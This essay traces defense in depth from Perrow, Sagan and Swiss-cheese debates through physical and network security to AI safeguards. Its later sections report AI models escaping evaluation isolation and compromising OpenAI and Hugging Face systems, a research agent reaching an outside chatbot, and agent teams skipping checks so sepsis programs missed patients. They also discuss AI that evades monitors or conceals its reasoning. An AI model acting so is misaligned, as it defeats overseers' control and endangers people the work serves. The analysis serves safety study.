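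The sociologist Charles Perrow had described this kind of danger in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His theory concerns systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that one event follows another fast, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however careful the staff. Such accidents may be rare, but he called them normal because they follow from how the system works. A new safety device is one more part that can fail or interact with the rest, so at some point adding more may do more harm than good.

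One of his examples was Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit. Its builders had added zirconium plates beneath the core at the urging of the government's safety advisers. The plates covered a metal cone that would spread out molten fuel in a meltdown, so that it could not collect and restart a chain reaction. In October 1966 one of these safety plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing two fuel assemblies to partly melt.

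The operators shut the reactor down and the public came to no harm, so the other layers worked. Fermi 1 shows that a safety device can start an accident, but not whether such devices start more accidents than they prevent. Perrow also offered no scale for measuring complexity or coupling, so an engineer cannot use his theory to calculate when to stop adding devices. He went further and concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

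### Relying on the other safeguard

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's argument to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, he described three ways redundancy can backfire.

One way extra safeguards can backfire is shared failure, in which an added unit creates a new danger to the whole system. Suppose each guard has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, and one disloyal guard is enough for a theft. The chance of having at least one disloyal guard is about 5 percent with five guards and 18 percent with twenty.

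People may also leave the checking to others, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85 percent reported it before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others could hear.

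Finally, people may take more risks because of the added safety. Each joint in Challenger's booster rockets had two rubber seals. Before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the rubber. The manufacturer still recommended launching, partly arguing that the second seal would hold if the first failed. But the cold had affected both seals, and a joint leaked, killing seven astronauts.

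Researchers who study *high-reliability organizations*, which run dangerous technology with few serious accidents, are more hopeful. Groups based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear power plants. They found that people could make redundancy work by using it constantly. During a carrier landing, sailors listen to several channels at once and check what the others are doing. In an emergency, Reason notes, control passes to the experts on the spot and returns to the normal hierarchy afterwards. Staff rehearse failures and treat small ones as possible signs of a wider problem. In one story these researchers tell, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Commanders stopped landings until the crew found it, then praised the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

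These researchers chose organizations with good records and seldom compared them with similar ones that had bad records, so it is hard to know which habits mattered. Some of the good records may also have been due to luck. Sagan found a series of alarming near misses in the American nuclear forces, whose record had looked excellent from outside. Both camps accept that a second checker is useful only if that person actually does the check. They disagree about how long an organization can keep its checks thorough when it is short of time and money.

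### AI agents that leave the checking to others

Researchers can rerun a team of AI agents with one order changed, which they can't do with an aircraft carrier. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

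With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. More capable models did not have larger gaps on every task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

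The transcripts suggest that diffusion of responsibility was a large part of the problem. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete sepsis program on real data and less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to attempt a fix. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The link was weaker for the recommender, where the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

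Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviews by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not reliably help, even when reviewers were explicitly told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, making every coder personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A safety specification written by the manager raised it by about 15 points on its own. The specification did not make the agents test more, so it probably worked by making them more cautious. Combining the two remedies raised the share by about 32 points, compared with 24 for a single agent, and was the most reliable option on both programming tasks.

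Sagan's guards all do the same job, whereas each coder had a separate part of the program. Any of the coders could check the whole program, but nobody had been told to. The safety lead fixes this, but the team now depends heavily on that one agent. All five models came from Anthropic, so a flaw they share could also affect the lead.

### Three objections to the cheese

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, calls Reason's model "complex linear." In his view, investigators who use it still explain an accident by adding up weaknesses along a path, and they strengthen barriers when they should study how causes and effects interact. His alternative, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), starts with ordinary work. Analysts map what each task needs, what it produces and how it varies from day to day, then look for variations that could reinforce one another. For the Überlingen accident,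 they would start with a normal night in Zurich. Resting one controller and doing maintenance when traffic is light are both understandable. A late arrival at a nearby airport took up much of the controller's attention that night, but such an arrival was not unusual.

Nancy Leveson, who had tested separately written programs with John Knight, considers Reason's Swiss cheese model a new version of the domino theory, in which the American safety engineer H. W. Heinrich compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes in 1931. She objects that Reason's model assumes the barriers are independent, treats the alignment of their holes as partly random, and leaves out causes other than missing barriers. Her own model, STAMP, presented in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as a control problem. Investigators ask what limits the system had to stay within, who or what enforced them,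 and whether each controller had an accurate picture of the situation. At Überlingen, for example, the air traffic controller did not know that the collision-avoidance system had given one aircraft the opposite command to his.

Sidney Dekker, a professor of safety science in Brisbane, objects that the model is static. In *Pure reason*, his tribute to Reason, he writes that it cannot capture how an organization drifts toward danger. He would ask how a one-person night shift became ordinary in Zurich. He also distrusts the habit of adding layers. Some hospitals gave nurses bright "do not disturb" vests to wear while they prepared drugs, but colleagues interrupted them more because the vests made them easier to find. Dekker would find and strengthen what allows people to do difficult work well, an approach he calls Safety Differently.

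The critics don't form a single school. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson accuses Hollnagel of attacking positions that nobody holds.

Reason himself wrote in 1997 that the search for remote causes might have gone too far. In 2006 he conceded that no experiment could refute his model, but he had never meant it as a testable scientific theory, and he thought its practical usefulness mattered more.

Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model on similar grounds, as a picture that lets people from different professions discuss an accident together. They add that the critics addressed only the simplified 2000 drawing. A 1995 version had arrows running in both directions between an organization and its defenses, and the model had included senior managers from the start. They also point out that both the critics and Reason, who ran a consultancy with Wreathall, had a commercial interest in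 accident models. That may explain the sharp tone of the debate, but it doesn't affect who is right.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, responds to the comparison with dominoes by pointing out that the first domino is enough to bring down the rest, whereas a hole in one slice is not enough to cause an accident. If any one barrier had worked, the accident would not have happened. This is a fair correction, and Hopkins is also right that Reason always looked for the causes behind human error. Dekker's complaint about drift is harder to dismiss. Reason wrote that the holes move, and Dekker recalls that he once drew a mouse nibbling at a slice, but the model does not explain what makes a hole grow. Hopkins's test also does not cover every accident. At Überlingen, removing a barrier that worked as designed would probably have prevented the collision too.

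## Layers against attackers and in AI safety

An engineer can estimate from past records how often floods will reach a power plant. Burglary is harder to predict, because a burglar may learn when the alarm is out of service and break in then. A safeguard's failure rate in accidents is an average over circumstances that nobody chose, so the same safeguard may fail far more often against an attacker who picks the time, place and method.

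Suppose two independent safeguards each miss 10 percent of random faults, so both miss 1 percent. An attacker who can keep trying at random without getting caught has a 63 percent chance of getting past both at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300. The attacker can then repeat whatever worked until somebody closes the gap. Some attackers can also create a common cause of failure, for example by cutting the power to both safeguards. The correlation between two layers' failures therefore depends partly on who is attacking and what they know.

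### Detection, delay and response

Physical security specialists plan around time. Sensors and patrols detect an intruder, doors and walls slow them down, and guards respond. American safes are rated on the same principle. The door of a TL-30 safe withstood testers' tools for 30 minutes, and the rating is based on the assumption that someone will arrive before a thief has worked for that long.

Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001) uses the term *critical detection point* for the last place where an alarm still leaves guards enough time to arrive. For example, a thief might have to break through a door that holds for three minutes and then a vault that holds for six, while the guards need seven minutes to arrive. If an alarm sounds before the thief starts on the door, nine minutes of work remain, and the guards arrive with two minutes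 to spare. If the first alarm sounds after the door gives way, only six minutes remain, and the guards arrive a minute too late. The critical detection point in this building is therefore outside the door.

That point determines which improvements are worth buying. If a sensor outside the door detects 90 percent of intruders, a second, independent sensor beside it raises the figure to 99 percent. Putting the second sensor just inside the door achieves nothing, because its alarm comes too late. Adding another door between that inner sensor and the vault, one that takes two minutes to get through, would make the sensor useful, because eight minutes would then remain. The same door placed outside all the sensors would only delay a thief nobody had detected.

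Detection, delay and response also combine differently from the levels of a reactor, because all three must work to stop a thief. Three independent reactor levels that each work 90 percent of the time all fail together once in a thousand times. If detection, delay and response each work 90 percent of the time, also independently, they stop only about 73 percent of thieves.

Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, draws the same distinction for nuclear sites. Fences, walls and doors are not independent layers, because they all contribute to detection or delay, which both depend on a response. Adding more of them provides redundancy within one function. Gregoire finds plenty of guidance on independent levels of defense for nuclear safety but none for nuclear security, and proposes security objectives for each of the five levels that safety engineers already use.

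### From buildings to computer networks

The US National Security Agency (NSA) adapted the idea for computer networks in *Defense in Depth*, a short guide from around 2000. The guide divides the work among people, technology and operations. Organizations need to train and screen people and control where they can go. Technology includes firewalls, encryption and tools that detect intrusions. Operations are the daily tasks of installing updates, watching for attacks and recovering from them. Each layer of defense needs all three to work, so they are not separate barriers that an attacker must get past in turn. A firewall, for example, provides little protection if nobody updates it or reads its warnings.

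The NSA assumed that even the best products have weaknesses and that an adversary will eventually find one. It therefore advised placing several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, each presenting a different obstacle and combining protection with detection. For example, a network might have one firewall at its outer edge and another farther in, both paired with intrusion detection. These layers are meant to make an attack riskier and more expensive, though not necessarily impossible.

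The security technologist Bruce Schneier reached similar conclusions about security in general in *Beyond Fear* (2003). He reserves the word "security" for protection against deliberate acts, and he calls it a weakest-link problem because attackers can look for the easiest way in. Three locks on a front door add no depth if a burglar can climb through an open window. Defense in depth helps only where the attacker must pass every layer. Schneier also recommends choke points, which force everyone through a narrow entrance that is easier to guard, and compartments, which limit what an intruder can reach after getting in. Two of his chapter titles give the logic of the vault example, that detection works where prevention fails and is useless without response.

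Delaying an intruder does less to protect a computer than a vault, because an intruder can copy a file in seconds and can often practice beforehand on a private copy of the same software without alerting the defender.

### Safeguards against misuse of AI

*Misuse safeguards* are measures to stop people from using an AI system to cause harm. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers five practices for preventing the most serious cases, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Two of them change the model, two control how people use it, and one informs the decision to release it.

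| Practice | What developers do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Remove dangerous material before the model learns from it | The filter misses material, or the model finds it online later |
| Post-training | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | A user disguises the request |
| Monitoring | Check requests and answers, block some, investigate others | Harmful use looks like legitimate work |
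| Access control | Limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users | An attacker steals or fakes an identity |
| Evaluation before release | Test the model's abilities and safeguards | Testers miss an ability or a weakness |

Filtering looks like the most attractive of these, because nobody can extract knowledge that a model never learned, but it is difficult in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists obstacles including cost, filtering errors, the internet's many languages and damage to data quality. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups filtering with "unlearning," which tries to remove dangerous knowledge after training.

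Post-training and monitoring can fail together because both may judge a request by its wording, so a convincing disguise may fool both. Access control complements them better because it depends on who is asking. OpenAI, for example, offers stronger cybersecurity and biology tools only to vetted defenders and researchers. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can run a copy without the developer's monitoring or access control. Only the safeguards built into the model itself remain, and further training can undo some of them. Evaluation affects safety only through the decisions developers base on it, so counting it as a fifth layer overstates the depth of the defense.

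Outsiders have trouble judging how well these safeguards work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is limited evidence of how effective they are across real-world uses, and developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

### What AI companies mean by defense in depth

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines defense in depth this way: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." The definition leaves out independence between layers. A fuller account came after an incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

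In August, OpenAI said its safeguards rested on monitoring, alignment and security (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four layers: alignment, isolation, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks that a model can reach. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring finds unusual behavior so that staff can intervene. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alert, according to a Japanese news article about the document (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*).

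At each stage of a model's development and release, OpenAI relies on only some of its four layers for most of the protection. During research, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start using the model for real work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI depends more on alignment, blocking and monitoring. After public release, it adds investigations that can connect suspicious activity across several accounts.

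In an incident on September 20, 2026, most of the delay in stopping a research agent came after a person had begun reviewing the problem. The agent had reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the job until two and a half hours after that.

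OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have saved little time in September if staff had still needed hours to decide. More importantly, the system now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The central control also fails safely, because the research models it governs stop producing output if it breaks down. Detection remains a limit, because an agent can do a great deal in 15 minutes.

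Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as skilled people at most mental work) uses a simpler scheme for misalignment, with two lines of defense. The first is to train and supervise the model so that it has the right aims. The second, which includes monitoring and access control, should limit harm even if the first fails, much as a bank's controls limit what a dishonest employee can steal. The company handles misuse separately, mainly by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them.

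The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applies "defense in depth" mainly to misuse. It calls for a series of layers, each meant to catch attempts that got past the earlier ones. Anthropic first applied these rules to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It used classifiers, programs that flag dangerous content, to check requests and answers in real time. It also reviewed conversations afterwards and paid outsiders to report ways around the safeguards.

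None of these three descriptions includes how often the company's layers fail together. OpenAI comes closest to claiming that its layers are independent. According to 日本時事新聞, after the September incident it added blocks at two layers that it considers independent of each other. The design may be sound, but one mistaken assumption by the engineers could still affect both layers.

Independent research gives reasons for caution about relying on layers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that layered safeguards that held up well against ordinary attacks could fail against an attack designed to defeat layers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied seven stacked safeguards and could not show that any two failed independently.

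A developer can partly avoid the problem by testing all the layers together under attack. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required such tests, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its research environment. These tests capture any correlation between the layers, so the developer doesn't have to assume they are independent. But the results depend on the skill and patience of the testers, who may not match a future attacker. OpenAI wants to go further and write *safety cases*, structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

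### Many weak layers or one strong one

OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that a sufficiently skilled attacker may defeat any number of weaker layers with little extra effort. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will stop government hackers who know of flaws that the vendors have not discovered. One highly secure layer would protect a company better against such attackers.

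Adding layers helps up to a point. Suppose that one attacker in a hundred is an expert who can defeat any ordinary layer, and that each layer independently stops 90 percent of the rest. One layer lets through about 11 percent of all attackers, and three let through about 1.1 percent. Ten let through 1 percent, nearly all of them experts, and more layers of the same kind will not lower that figure. The experts' skill is a common cause of failure across all the layers. Layering still stops almost all the amateurs, which is very valuable against shoplifting or email fraud but much less reassuring where a single success could kill thousands of people.

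The argument is weaker when layers take time to defeat. If an expert needs one minute for each of ten flimsy doors, and an alarm sounds at the first, guards who need seven minutes will arrive in time, even though no single door could stop the expert. OscarD similarly defends layering on the grounds that a layer that fails to stop an attack may still delay it, reveal it or make it more expensive. So the objection applies mainly to layers whose only effect is to block an attempt or let it through.

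The value of delay and detection in AI misuse safeguards depends on how the developer can respond. A blocked request can alert the developer, who can close the account, but the attacker may open another. Once a model has given someone dangerous instructions, the developer cannot take them back. Extra layers make it harder to find a way through, but if the first person to succeed publishes the method, everyone else can use it with little effort. The layers therefore give lasting protection only if the developer notices the breach and repairs the safeguards quickly.

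Relying on one strong layer is also difficult in practice, because somebody has to build it and show that it is strong. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to be the only layer. OscarD would prefer one clear, checkable argument that a superhuman AI is safe to several vaguer ones, but concedes that such arguments are hard to find and may contain unforeseen flaws. Both problems are reasons to keep other layers.

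In the comments, zeshen objected that safety engineering never treated layering as a choice between many weak barriers and one good one. Even an excellent barrier is imperfect and needs another behind it, zeshen argued, but that doesn't justify making any of them weak. OscarD answered that resources are limited and someone must decide how to divide them. Zeshen's account of the engineering tradition is largely right. The nuclear rule against running a reactor with a layer missing exists to keep operators from neglecting one layer because they have others. But a company with ten safety engineers must still decide whether to put them all on one monitor or spread them over five safeguards, and the rule doesn't address that choice.

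According to OscarD's essay, a single researcher may do best to concentrate on one layer, while a large program gains from spreading its effort across several, because each further addition to a layer helps less and different layers draw on different skills. Like Perrow, OscarD warns that added layers can interact in harmful ways, and notes that this can give an attacker new openings. OscarD also worries that researchers might find alignment so daunting that they build many minor defenses and neglect the main problem.

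### When the AI is the opponent

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection to an article about Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques. The commenter argued that if the AI is an intelligent adversary, it doesn't matter whether failures are correlated, because it can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The commenter concluded that AI safety should learn from fields that face intelligent opponents.

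The commenter is right that a correlation measured on accidental failures may be a poor guide to deliberate ones. The isolation around an aligned model has to contain only mistakes, but if alignment fails, it may have to contain a capable system that is trying to get out. Failure of the first layer therefore makes failure of the second more likely, so the two are not independent even if they share no equipment, staff or software. Testing containment with a cooperative model doesn't measure whether it would hold against a system trying to escape, so a better test is to have strong models attack it.

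Studying correlations can still help defenders against an opponent. An opponent can cause joint failures only by exploiting something the layers share or by exploiting separate weaknesses at the same time. Defenders can list shared networks, passwords, suppliers and training methods to find where such an attack is easiest. Dung and Mai also considered hostile AI, including deception and collusion among their seven conditions for failure.

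An AI also has fewer safe opportunities to experiment than an anonymous attacker on the internet. If monitoring works, one failed attempt to escape can lead its developers to stop the model, examine it and change its training. Developers lose this advantage if they don't notice the attempts, or if they notice and carry on regardless.

People disagree about how far to treat today's models as opponents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that the AI safety community largely sees the recent incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they seek a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. Ordinary security work should prevent most repeats if the main cause was poor isolation, but if it was the models' aims, each more capable model will strain the same barriers more.

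Monitoring is especially vulnerable in the second case. A model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that does not, and OpenAI tests for this difference during training and before release. A model that learned to conceal its reasoning as well as its aims would defeat alignment and weaken monitoring at the same time, so safety would depend mostly on isolation and blocking.
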